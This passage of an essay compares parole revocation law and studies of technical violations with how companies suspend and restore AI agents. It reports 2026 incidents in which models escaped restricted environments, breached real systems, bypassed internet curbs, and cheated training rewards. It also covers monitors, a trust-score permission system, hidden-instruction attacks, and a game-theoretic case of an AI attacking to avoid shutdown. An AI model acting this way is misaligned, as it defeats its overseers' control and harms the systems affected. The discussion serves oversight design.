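A 50% threshold for revocation implies, under the formula for bail cutoffs, that revoking wrongly is as bad as leaving a violator free. If "beyond reasonable doubt" means about 95% certainty, the standard for criminal trials implies that a wrongful conviction is 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. A well-calibrated judge who ordered revocation in 100 cases, each with 60% certainty, would send about 40 people to prison for violations they had not committed.

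The usual justification is that a jury or a guilty plea has already established the original crime, and that the person's liberty was conditional from the start. *United States v. Haymond* (2019) limited this reasoning. Andre Haymond had served 38 months for possessing child sexual abuse images and was on supervised release when officers found more images on his phone. The judge found the new offence proved only by a preponderance of the evidence, but a federal statute required him to imprison Haymond for at least five years and allowed a life sentence. The judge said he would otherwise probably have given two years or less.

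Five justices found this unconstitutional without a jury, but not for the same reason. Justice Breyer's narrower opinion controls. He objected to the statute's combination of three features: it applied to a list of specific crimes, took away the judge's discretion, and imposed a long minimum term. He accepted ordinary revocations, so judges still decide nearly all revocations without a jury.

### The federal grades of violation

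Federal policy sorts violations into three grades. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Supervised Release Amendment* (2025) summarises the version that took effect in November 2025:

| Grade | Conduct | Officer's duty to report | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Violent, drug and certain weapons offences punishable by more than a year in prison; any offence punishable by more than 20 years | Promptly | Generally appropriate |
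| B | Other offences punishable by more than a year | Promptly | Often appropriate |
| C | Lesser offences and technical violations | Promptly, unless the violation is minor, isolated and poses no undue risk | May be appropriate |

The earlier policy, though only advisory, called for revocation for every Grade A or B violation. The revised policy calls for an individual assessment, which can lead to a warning, extra help, new conditions, a longer term or an end to supervision. It also recommends that judges consider a summons instead of a warrant, where appropriate, to avoid unnecessary harm.

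The grade depends on what the person did, even if nobody charged him with a crime. A separate statute still requires revocation for possessing drugs or a firearm, refusing a drug test, or failing four of them, though a judge can make an exception for treatment after a failed test.

A company could grade an agent's breaches the same way. The split invoice would be a Grade C violation. A short list of acts, such as changing a supplier's bank details, could switch the agent off automatically.

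### What revocation may punish

In *Esteras v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court barred judges from using a supervised release violation to correct an original sentence that now seems too light.

Edgardo Esteras pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiring to distribute heroin and was sentenced to 12 months in prison and six years of supervised release. Three years into his supervision, the mother of his children alleged that he had threatened to kill her and fired three rounds into her vehicle. The criminal charges were dismissed at her request, but the federal judge found that Esteras had violated his conditions. The advisory range was 6 to 12 months in prison. The judge imposed 24, saying that his earlier sentences had been "rather lenient" and that the new one should promote respect for the law.

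Federal law gives ten factors for judges to consider at sentencing, but the statute on revoking supervised release lists only eight of them. One of the two it omits is the need for just punishment for the offence. In this case, the government argued that judges must consider the eight and may consider the others. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that judges may consider only the eight, and sent the case back. It reasoned that judges may already give a listed factor no weight, so if they could also consider unlisted factors, leaving one off the list would have almost no effect.

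A judge can still consider the original crime as evidence that the public needs protection, for example if it was violent, but can't add time as further punishment for it. In dissent, Justice Alito considered separating these two uses unworkable. The majority replied that courts often ask judges and juries to use evidence for one purpose and ignore it for another.

The ruling may change judges' explanations more than their sentences. Another judge could give Esteras 24 months for the same conduct and cite only deterrence and public safety. If the defendant doesn't object at the time, an appeals court will reverse only if the judge clearly relied on the improper reason. The Court also left open whether a judge may punish the violation itself, as a breach of trust. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have ruled out retribution altogether.

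A similar rule could be useful for AI agents, even though retribution against software would achieve nothing. A manager might shut an agent down to placate an angry customer or to make up for having set its limits too generously. A written reason that refers only to future risk would help expose such decisions and direct attention to what the company could fix.

### A person who disappears

*Rico v. United States* (2026) concerns someone who avoided supervision altogether. *SCOTUS WIN! Abscondment Does Not Automatically Extend Term of Supervised Release* (2026), a post on a federal public defenders' website, gives the dates. Isabel Rico left prison for the second time in December 2017, with supervision due to end in June 2021. She moved without telling her probation officer, and a judge issued a warrant in 2018. She committed a drug offence in January 2022, and the authorities found her in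 January 2023.

The lower courts treated the supervision period as still running while Rico was missing, so the drug offence counted as a Grade A violation. She got 16 months in prison and two more years of supervision. The Supreme Court reversed 8–1 because the statute does not automatically extend a term when someone absconds.

The ruling has a small effect, according to *Court repudiates extension of federal supervised release while a defendant absconds* (Cooke, 2026). A court can still punish violations from before the term expired if it issued a warrant or summons in time, and it may consider later crimes when it does so. Justice Alito dissented because he thought the lower court had already acted within those limits.

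When Rico's term expired, she was free of supervision, but an AI agent should lose its access when its permission expires. If the wholesale company loses track of a running agent, credentials that lapse on a fixed date will limit the damage. A parole board could not defend a similar rule that sent people back to prison because their officer had lost their file.

### Recall in England and Wales

England and Wales hold the hearing after the person returns to prison. When someone released on licence, the equivalent of parole, breaks a condition, the probation service can ask for recall. Officials acting for the Justice Secretary revoke the licence, and the police arrest the person. The person must receive reasons and can challenge the decision afterwards.

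When a fixed-term recall ends, the prison releases the person automatically. The Sentencing Act 2026 sets the usual term at 56 days for people on standard determinate sentences, with exceptions for those who pose the greatest risk. Under the older rules the term was 14 or 28 days. After other types of recall, the independent Parole Board decides whether to release the person again, either from the case papers or at an oral hearing.

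This system acts faster than the American one, but a person recalled by mistake loses some liberty before anyone independent can correct the error. Review is even less useful when the recall is for a short fixed term, because the person may be released before a challenge succeeds. Suspending first and reviewing later makes much more sense for software, since a few days' suspension harms an agent little or not at all.

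### How AI companies withdrew autonomy in 2026

AI developers withdrew permissions from their own models several times in 2026. The company concerned made the decision each time.

| What the company stopped | Who found the problem | Evidence | Condition for restoring access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | OpenAI, by monitoring limited use | Unwanted actions during real work | New tests, more training and a monitor that follows whole sessions |
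| Anthropic: cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Anthropic, after a disclosure by OpenAI; the UK AI Security Institute reported another case | Models' actions on real systems during tests | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | The same investigation | The same incidents | A similar blocking monitor, with manual review for some |
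| OpenAI: work on Astra, in August | OpenAI | Signs of critical hacking ability | Move to more secure environments |
| OpenAI: tool use by its most capable models, in September | An internal alert and a human reviewer | One training run that reached the internet | Proof of the repair and further security testing |

The first case most resembles a parole violation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and that staff were using under monitoring. The model was told to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, but it got out of its restricted environment and also posted them publicly on GitHub. Its instructions conflicted, because the benchmark it was working on told participants to post there. A parole board would treat the conflict as a mitigating circumstance, but it doesn't excuse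 getting out of the restricted environment.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and built a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. The company then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out, and an outside reviewer might have rated it differently.

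OpenAI restored only limited access and kept monitoring, and had seen no serious evasion in the first several weeks. When the new monitor flags a possible violation, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can decide that the alarm was false and let the model continue. The user knows the task well but wants it finished, so they are not the neutral decision-maker that *Morrissey* requires.

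Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a partial restoration. In three incidents, Claude models without their usual cyber safeguards had gained unauthorised access to real systems after an outside tester's environment mistakenly allowed internet access. OpenAI's report of an escape prompted the investigation that found the incidents. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that the tests dated back to April, so up to three months passed between a breach and its discovery. In a separate post, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

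By the end of August, Anthropic had restarted its internal and external cyber evaluations and most of its training. Some high-risk training environments stayed closed until they could be reviewed by hand, and others until a better monitor was ready. Outside testers had to agree to isolate their test environments, state in each prompt what was off limits, and monitor runs as they happened. Anthropic also planned an independent review by METR. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) based its account of the pauses on the company's own post, so the public had little besides Anthropic's word on whether the conditions for restarting were strict enough.

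OpenAI paused AI training in August partly because of what a model might be able to do, which resembles quarantine more than revocation. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) links the pause to the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had also determined on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It let some Astra work continue where security was already strict enough and moved safety research to the new environments first. It restarted its largest planned training run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

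According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company also adopted a rule that staff must pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious breach is false. This reverses the burden of proof in a revocation hearing, where the state has to prove the violation. The reversal is reasonable when a mistaken pause wastes only computing time.

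The 30-minute rule seems to have failed its first public test. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and that staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the rule covered this run, as its terms suggest, the response took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

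OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its systems further. It decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had already penalised the behaviour correctly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which implies that it had lifted at least part of the wider pause by then.

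### Restoring access is the weaker step

Revocation procedures for people guard against sending someone to prison too easily. AI companies, however, lose money while a model is idle, so their decision to switch it back on needs an independent check most.

Anthropic's own records suggest how this can go wrong. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and staff had to recertify each repaired environment before using it. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. But human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. Anthropic has since begun tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

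In August, American lawmakers were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill that would require companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. The 2026 cases suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic could already do this, though sometimes slowly. A rule about who may restart a model, and on what evidence, would add more than this requirement.

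### Repair and appeal

Ray can challenge a decision about him at a revocation hearing, but people harmed by an AI agent often have no way to challenge what it did. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers, and recorded which safeguards each one clearly described.

| Feature | Clearly described | Partly described |
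|---|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 | 15 |
| Logs or monitoring | 37 | 23 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| An independent checker | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair harm | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

Only one document clearly described a route for challenges, and it covered contestable AI in general rather than a working agent. Shi and DiFranzo argue that detailed logs can hide the lack of such a route, because a company can show everything its agent did and still offer no remedy.

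The counts need some caution because one person did the coding and nobody has checked it independently. The researchers also chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and a company may have a complaints department that its engineers' papers don't mention. Even so, the difference between 37 and 1 is too large for a few coding errors to explain.

Shi and DiFranzo propose following a single action through seven stages, from the permission that allowed it to the route for challenging it. Suppose the invoice agent wrongly marks a sole trader's bill as a duplicate. The company's log will show the mistake, but the trader can't see the log and may not know that an agent rejected the bill. If the company gave the trader a reference number for the decision, the stated reason and the name of someone who can reverse it, the trader could get the error corrected. This costs the company much less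 than a hearing.

### Why anyone is owed a hearing

*Morrissey* rests mainly on the parolee's liberty. The Court observed that a parolee can work, live with family and form lasting attachments, and that ending this liberty inflicts a grievous loss even though it was conditional. A language model that pays invoices has no comparable life to lose, so this reason does not apply to it.

The Court also gave a reason that applies to AI agents, which is that society has an interest in not revoking parole because of false information or a poor assessment of the parolee. A hearing improves accuracy because the parolee, who is most likely to spot a mistake in the file, can point it out. In the invoice agent's case, the clerk, the vendor and the supplier each have part of the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. The company could ask all three, and replay the payment under the same conditions to see whether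 the agent splits the invoice again.

The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a model can give plausible reasons that aren't what caused the action, and one that has misbehaved may have learned to give reassuring ones. The company could still ask for an explanation, if only to find out what to test.

Other people's interests are another reason. If the company withdraws the agent's permission, suppliers may wait weeks for their money, and a small firm might miss its payroll. People can come to depend on an AI service for much more serious things, such as reading documents aloud to them or managing their medication. They have a claim to notice and a substitute, and perhaps a say in the decision.

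In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court decided how much procedure due process requires by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost. It allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits before a full hearing because he could have one afterwards. By inference, the same test would usually support suspending an AI agent first and reviewing the decision soon after.

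Suppose pausing the invoice agent for an afternoon costs $300 in clerks' time, while leaving a faulty agent running costs $6,000. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 300/(300 + 6,000), or about 5%. Requiring proof on the balance of probabilities would leave the agent running in many cases where the company should stop it. If pausing the agent also cost $6,000, because hundreds of suppliers would go unpaid, the threshold would rise to 50%.

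### Whether an AI system has interests to protect

Future AI systems may have goals of their own and the ability to resist losing their permissions. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law should then give AI systems some rights in order to protect people. Their argument concerns systems that are at least as capable as humans and have goals that conflict with ours, whether or not those systems are conscious.

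In one model, humans and an AI system each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting the system down or retraining it counts as an attack by humans. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000 points, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. Threatening to punish the system doesn't deter it, because it already expects people to switch it off.

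Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down would be a reliable remedy. In their second game, humans respect this right but can still force the system to work for them. The system gets 1,500 if it obeys and 1,000 if it fights, so it does better by obeying, and its owners then get 3,500. But if fighting were worth 1,600 to the system, it would fight. People also can't credibly promise to keep honouring such a right as systems become more capable. A right to a hearing before shutdown would probably have the same weaknesses.

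They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. For example, an AI system might supply a medical treatment in return for computing power, which would benefit both sides. If each deal makes future deals more valuable, peace eventually brings greater benefits than a single successful attack. They acknowledge that these rights would not remove every risk.

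Supporters of this approach add that a system with a lawful way to pursue its goals has less reason to hide them. Some also hold that the preferences of a sufficiently sophisticated AI system matter morally in themselves. Critics reply that a system with different goals will look for ways around any rule that hinders it, including those on contracts and property. Owning property would not stop it from committing an untraceable crime that it expected to benefit from. Human cooperation may also depend on a strong wish to fit in, which an AI system might lack. Supporters answer that people with very different aims often live together peacefully because their institutions make cooperation worthwhile.

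Anthropic takes a position between these. Its constitution, published in January 2026 to describe the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models, treats their moral status as uncertain. Anthropic promises to explain its reasoning to Claude, seek its views on major decisions that affect it, develop ways for it to register disagreement, and give it more autonomy as trust grows. In return, it asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including a decision to pause it, even when Claude disagrees. These promises partly resemble the notice, reasons and chance to speak in *Morrissey*, but Anthropic judges its own compliance, so there is no neutral decision-maker.

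The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejected this approach in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She argued that people design and own robots and remain responsible for them, and that we should avoid building machines that we would owe anything to. On this view, a hearing for an AI agent is a distraction that could help its owner escape blame.

The vendor could keep a copy of a suspended model and its records, an inexpensive precaution that both sides could accept. A later reviewer could then test whether the suspension was justified, and the company could reverse it if it wasn't.

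## Whether broken rules reveal danger

Ray Dolan hurt nobody by missing two appointments, and the wholesale company lost no money when its agent split an invoice. A supervisor might still respond harshly, because the threat of punishment could make people follow the rules or because a small breach could be a warning of something worse. The trials of intensive supervision and HOPE found little sign that threats work. A 2011 change in North Carolina's law gave researchers a good way to test whether small breaches are a useful warning.

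### The scale of revocation

American state prisons admitted about 497,000 people in 2023. Nearly 200,000 of them had violated probation or parole, including more than 110,000 with technical violations, according to the Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Supervision Violations and Their Impact on Incarceration*. The center estimates that states spent $10 billion that year imprisoning people for supervision violations, including over $3 billion for technical ones. Criminal Legal News points out that the true scale is larger because national counts leave out most people in local jails.

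The center also argues that people on supervision don't commit a disproportionate share of crime, because returns to prison for new crimes equalled less than 2% of all arrests. But that figure compares prison admissions with arrests, and most arrests don't lead to prison. Rose's *Who Gets a Second Chance?* (2021) reports that 29% of people on supervised probation in North Carolina had a new arrest within a year.

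### Technical or criminal

Estimates of the share of revocations that are technical vary widely. *The Impacts of Parole Supervision* (Brinkman, Jordan and Neal, 2026) cites one estimate of 87% for parole and another of just under two-thirds.

The same conduct can be recorded as either a technical violation or a new crime. An officer who learns that someone has used drugs may be able to report a failed test or a drug offence. Researchers can also classify the same revocation differently. A judge revoked Edgardo Esteras's supervised release over an alleged shooting after the criminal charges had been dropped. A researcher who counts convictions would call that revocation technical, while one who counts charges would call it a new crime. Neither method is clearly right, because some people commit crimes without being convicted and others are charged with crimes they didn't commit.

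If officers record some crimes as technical violations, technical violations will seem to predict crime partly because some of them are crimes. Rose therefore ignored the officers' codes and counted a revocation as technical only if the police had not arrested the person first.

### North Carolina's reform

Before the reform, a judge in North Carolina could send someone to prison for breaking any probation rule. For violations on or after December 1, 2011, a judge could revoke probation only for a new crime, for absconding, or after two earlier short confinements. For other violations, the judge could order up to 90 days in custody. Among people with felony convictions, those who kept their probation because of the reform spent roughly 170 to 200 fewer days locked up for technical violations.

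Of people who began supervised probation between 2006 and 2010, 62% had at least one recorded violation. Half had a violation for unpaid fees, 29% for not reporting to their officer and 18% for a positive drug test, but only 4% for a new felony charge.

Rose compared people on supervised probation with others on unsupervised probation, who had no officer and almost never lost their probation over technical violations. The reform hardly affected the unsupervised group, so changes in its arrest rate show what would probably have happened to the supervised group without the reform. The two groups' arrest rates had moved together for more than three years before the reform. The main comparison covers 546,006 terms of probation.

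After the reform, the share of people who lost their probation for technical violations in the first year fell by 5.3 percentage points, from about 15%. The share with a new arrest rose by 2.0 points. If the extra arrests were all of people who would have gone to prison under the old rules, then about 37% of them (2.0/5.3) were arrested within the year.

Rose's error rates imply the following counts for every 1,000 people on probation. The table leaves out about 94 people who would have lost their probation under either set of rules, for violations such as absconding.

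| | Arrested within a year if left free | Not arrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison under the old rules only | 20 | 33 | 53 |
| Kept their probation under both | 286 | 567 | 853 |
| **Total** | 306 | 600 | 906 |

The old rules imprisoned 20 of the 306 future arrestees, or about 6%, and 33 of the 600 people who would have had no arrest, also about 6%. A judge who picked 53 people at random would have imprisoned about 18 future arrestees.

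The likelihood ratio is the share of reoffenders who break a rule divided by the share of non-reoffenders who break it. A ratio of 1 means that breaking the rule gives no information about whether someone will reoffend. Here the ratio is 6.4%/5.6%, or about 1.1.

The comparison slightly understates how well broken rules predict arrest. Many revocations came months into the first year, so the people spared had less time left to be caught for something else. Rose also compares the 37% with the 29% arrest rate before the reform, which makes the rules look more predictive than the table's 34% (306 of 906) does. The 29% is lower partly because people already in prison could not be arrested. With either benchmark, broken rules are a weak signal, and the 37% could plausibly be anything from 28% to 46%.

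### Different results by race

The average hides a large difference between Black probationers and everyone else:

| | Black | Nonblack |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in technical revocations | 7.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Rise in arrests | 2.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Arrested, among those spared prison | 31% | 56% |
| Arrested, among everyone in the comparison | 38% | 31% |
| Non-reoffenders whom the old rules imprisoned | 9.1% | 2.5% |
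| Reoffenders whom the old rules imprisoned | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.7 | 2.8 |

A violation was a moderately useful warning for nonblack probationers but useless for Black probationers. Among Black probationers, it may even have indicated slightly lower risk, though the margin of error is wide enough that it may have been unrelated to risk. Differences in the risk of arrest explain less than a tenth of the racial gap in revocations.

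Rose found little sign that officers or judges caused the racial gap by treating people differently. Black and nonblack probationers who broke the same rule were equally likely to go to prison for it. The gap was as large for failed drug tests, which a computer system schedules, as for missed appointments, which an officer can overlook. The rules seem to have been harder for Black probationers to keep, perhaps because they had less money or less access to transport. The result was again unequal false positives, this time from a list of conditions rather than a score.

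### Unpaid fees and other rules

The reform changed the penalty for several rules at once, so the main comparison can't show which rules were informative. To separate them, Rose used a statistical model that estimates each person's weekly chance of an arrest and of each type of violation. The model makes use of the many people who had more than one term of probation. If the same people tend to miss appointments in one term and be arrested in another, the two tendencies are probably linked. Rose then simulated three years of probation under different sets of rules.

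Unpaid fees were the worst signal of future offending. In the simulation for Black men, punishing drug violations instead of fee violations would catch 2 to 3 percentage points more of the future reoffenders and imprison 12 points fewer of the people who wouldn't reoffend. Part of the reason is that debts build up slowly, and many of the riskiest people are arrested before they fall far behind. Black men who couldn't pay were also less likely to reoffend than those who could, so an unpaid fee is mostly a sign that someone is short of money.

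Drug and reporting violations were better predictors, and about equally good. Ray's missed appointments are therefore a better warning than a missed payment would have been, though still a weak one.

The rules predict crime badly, which isn't surprising because prediction is only one of their purposes. Rose spent several days with probation officers in Durham, and most described their job as making sure people kept their conditions rather than identifying the most dangerous among them.

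### Costs and changed behaviour

Revoking probation costs the state money but also saves some, because people in prison can't be arrested and sentenced again. For every $100 that North Carolina spent on revoking probation for rule violations, it saved about $35 on imprisoning people for new arrests. To justify the other $65, each arrest that revocation prevented would have to spare society about $40,000 in harm. That figure was about twice as high for Black probationers as for others. The most common new offence was a minor misdemeanour, but a few very serious crimes can account for most of the total harm. Estimates of the harm prevented were too imprecise to show whether revocation was worth its cost. The calculation also leaves out prisoners' lost earnings and the harm that prison does to them, so it understates the cost of revocation.

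The 37% estimate depends on the assumption that nobody changed their behaviour when the penalty changed. If people had started committing more crimes because they no longer feared prison for a failed drug test, some of the extra arrests would have involved people who would not have been imprisoned under the old rules. Rose tested this by looking only at arrests before a person's first rule violation, which revocation could not have prevented. The rate of these arrests did not change, and neither did the rate of rule-breaking.

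The test could have missed a change in the arrest rate of about 2% either way, or roughly 0.65 points over a year. By a rough calculation, a change of that size would move the 37% to between 25% and 49%. Rose's model also estimates that the weekly chance of arrest rose by less than 0.1 points. But a rise of even 0.04 points a week would add up to about two points over a year, which is the whole increase in arrests. The comparison of early arrests is therefore the better evidence that behaviour stayed much the same.

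### Evidence from other reforms

The evidence from other reforms is mixed, partly because they changed different things. In 2000, Kansas ended supervision after prison for some people with minor offences who had been imprisoned for breaking probation. According to Rose, Sakoda found that the share who returned to prison within three years fell by 31 percentage points, with no effect on new felony convictions that led to prison. Lofstrom and Raphael studied California, which sharply limited the use of prison for technical parole violations in 2011. Brinkman and colleagues report that the prison population there fell quickly, with little evidence that crime rose. Their own study of shorter supervision in Illinois also found no rise in crime.

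These results seem more favourable to leniency than Rose's, but they use less sensitive outcome measures. Many of the extra arrests in North Carolina were for minor offences, which would not appear in a count of felony prison sentences. In California, the county comparison covered only violent crime.

The strongest opposing evidence also comes from North Carolina. The law that limited revocation for people on probation also added nine months of supervision for lower-level prisoners who would previously have been released without any. Brinkman and colleagues report that Banan and Macdonald (2025) found this raised the share who returned to prison within a year by 15 percentage points. Returns for new convictions fell, but about a quarter of the newly supervised people went back for breaking a condition. *The Effects of Post-Release Supervision on Crime and Recidivism*, Banan's earlier version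 of the study, reports less violent and property crime during supervision. Banan attributes this more to deterrence than to locking people up, but that split depends on assumptions about how many of the people sent back would otherwise have offended.

*From Custody to Community* (Grant and McIntyre, 2026) also found a benefit in England and Wales, where supervision reduced reoffending by 15% in the first four weeks after release and by 5.5% at three years. The early reduction was partly due to the authorities recalling prolific offenders to prison. About one in seven supervised people was recalled, typically for up to 14 days, according to ADR UK's *From custody to community*, and reoffending fell most when recalls were most common.

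| Reform | Returns to prison | New crime |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina: fewer revocations on probation | Technical revocations down 5.3 points | Arrests up 2.0 points |
| Kansas: supervision ended for some | Down 31 points over three years | No change in felony convictions leading to prison |
| California: fewer returns for technical parole violations | Prison population down sharply | Little evidence of a rise |
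| North Carolina: supervision added after prison | Up 15 points within a year | Returns for new convictions down |
| England and Wales: supervision after prison | About one in seven recalled | Reoffending down 15% at first, 5.5% at three years |

Supervision after prison may therefore prevent some crime even if a broken rule is a poor guide to who will commit it. Broken rules may have been a better guide in the English recalls, which seem to have caught people who were offending often. But probation staff know a person's record when they ask for a recall, so they may have chosen prolific offenders by their history and used the breach only as the legal ground.

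### AgentCap's trust score

Some permission systems for AI agents also treat broken rules as signs of danger. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools. The agent must request every action, and the software checks each request against a policy that people wrote in advance. If the request passes, the software issues a token that permits that action for a short time. In a banking example, the agent must check the balance before it sends money, and the recipient's name must come from a trusted source, so a fraudster can't redirect a payment by hiding an instruction in a document.

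AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.8. Each anomaly removes 30% of the current score, so three in a row reduce it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. After the second anomaly the agent can no longer make changes, and after the third it loses all its permissions. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so an agent needs about 79 normal outcomes to recover from 0.56 to 0.8. In the banking example, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single anomaly would stop a new agent from sending money until its score recovered.

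An anomaly can be an action the agent carried out that the surrounding system labelled suspicious, or just a request that AgentCap refused. Both carry the same 30% penalty.

There is a good argument for counting refused actions as warning signs. AgentCap mainly guards against attackers who take control of an agent through hidden instructions. A hijacked agent may try one forbidden action after another until something works, and a system that ignored failed attempts would give it unlimited tries.

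But AgentCap also refuses requests for harmless reasons, such as a skipped step. In tests without any attack, it lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points, partly because it refused some legitimate requests. Suppose the invoice agent asks to pay a supplier before it has matched the order. AgentCap refuses, the agent rewords the request twice, and after the third refusal it loses all its permissions. The refusals show only that the agent doesn't know the right order of steps, but the score counts them as three separate warnings.

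Counting every refused request against an agent could also discourage it from asking permission. A parolee who asks his officer whether he may visit his sister in another state has not broken a rule, even if the officer says no. If an agent has learned to protect its score and can act without asking, penalizing each refusal gives it a reason to do so.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 versions of the scoring rule, with different penalties and thresholds. Agents lost all their permissions after one to ten anomalies, and no version blocked the legitimate request included in each trial. One legitimate request per trial is too few to estimate how often the score would penalize a harmless agent. The tests also measured how quickly the score reacts to anomalies, but not whether agents with more anomalies later do more harm. In other tests, AgentCap greatly reduced successful attacks, from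 33% to none for one model, but it can do that by refusing bad requests, regardless of how the score changes afterwards.

Each score covers only one agent, which is another weakness if a company runs many copies with the same faults. If a thousand copies each made the same forbidden request once, each would still score 0.56.

### Which breaches are signals

Rose's method suggests how a company could choose which breaches should count. Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent has records of 10,000 working sessions, 100 of which ended in a harmful payment. It checks which breaches had occurred earlier in the same session. These numbers are invented:

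| Earlier breach | Harmful sessions (of 100) | Harmless sessions (of 9,900) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm after the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request refused because of a skipped step | 30 | 2,475 | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| Payment split to get under the limit | 20 | 50 | 40 | 29% |
| Attempt to switch off the log | 5 | 1 | About 500 | 83% |

Skipped steps are the software equivalent of unpaid parole fees. They come before many of the harmful payments, but only because they are common in all sessions. Split payments are a much stronger signal, though most sessions with one still end without harm because harm is rare. Attempts to switch off the log are the strongest signal, but they occur in only five of the 100 harmful sessions. There are only six cases in all, too few for the 83% rate of harm to be reliable.

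The strongest signs of danger are probably acts that have few innocent explanations and make other misconduct harder to detect, such as tampering with a monitor, using a password the agent was not given, or misreporting what it has done. Splitting a payment to get under a limit would come next, since it does what the limit was meant to stop. Formatting errors and skipped steps would come last. Real breaches might not follow this order, because common sense can mislead, as it did in suggesting that people who don't pay their court fees were the ones to worry about.

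When an agent requests a payment using bank details that appear only in the invoice, the request may be strong evidence that a fraudster has tampered with the invoice, but weak evidence about the agent in general. The company should hold the payment and check the document. It would learn more about the agent by testing whether other copies of the agent obey the same hidden instruction.

### How to measure them

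A company that switches an agent off after every breach will never learn whether the breach predicted harm. Rose's study of North Carolina's probation reform had the same problem with absconding. Judges could still revoke probation for absconding after the reform, so the reform gave Rose no evidence about whether people who abscond are dangerous.

The company can get around this by letting the agent keep working while a clerk approves each payment. The clerk then sees what the agent would have done, and nobody loses money. A parole board can't watch what a prisoner would have done at home. The method works less well if the agent can tell someone is checking and behaves better as a result.

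For minor breaches, the company could also choose at random which agents to pause and which to leave running with closer checks. If an agent tries to switch off the log, the company should always stop it, but the vendor could still run copies of it on a simulated accounting system to see what they do next.

The measure of harm has to be separate from the monitor that records breaches. If one program flags both, and it flags foreign invoices too readily, it will report more breaches and more harm among them, and the two will seem linked. The company could measure harm from supplier complaints and the clerk's random Friday sample. It should count only breaches recorded before the harm, because a breach discovered while investigating a bad payment could not have served as a warning.

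Rose studied more than half a million probation terms, but one wholesale company might see only five harmful payments in a year. It would need to pool its records with those of the vendor's other customers and check the results again whenever the vendor replaced the model.

### What a false alarm costs

The value of a warning also depends on what happens to the people it wrongly flags. Before the reform, people who lost felony probation in North Carolina served 221 days on average. If 37 of every 100 would have been arrested within the first year, the other 63 lost more than half a year on average because of a prediction that was wrong, at least for that year.

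The same accuracy would be more than enough to justify pausing software. In the earlier example, pausing an agent cost $300 and leaving a faulty one running cost $6,000. At those costs, pausing 100 agents, 37 of them faulty, would waste $18,900 on the 63 good ones and prevent $222,000 in losses. Pausing was worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeded about 5%, so in the invented table an agent would be paused after a split payment or an attempt to switch off the log, but not after a skipped step.

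Parole officers and companies that run AI agents face opposite pressures. Brinkman and colleagues point out that officers risk public shame or discipline if they fail to revoke the parole of someone who later commits a serious crime, and found no state that rewards officers when their parolees do well. This encourages officers to revoke parole too often, while the cost of idle software encourages companies to pause their agents too rarely.

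A company can also avoid a pause by choosing a mild label. An employee reviewing an incident may be able to record the same act as a configuration error or as an attempt to evade a control, much as a probation officer may be able to record drug use as a technical violation or a crime. Rose dealt with the officers' labels by going back to the arrest records. An outside reviewer could do the same for an AI agent if the company kept the agent's activity log alongside the label its staff chose.

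## How a clean record counts, and when supervision should end

Several years without an arrest are much stronger evidence that someone is safe than a broken rule usually is that someone is dangerous. Criminologists have estimated how many years are needed, which helps to decide when supervision should end. The estimates are harder to apply to an AI agent, because its developer may replace it within months.

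### Why risk falls with time

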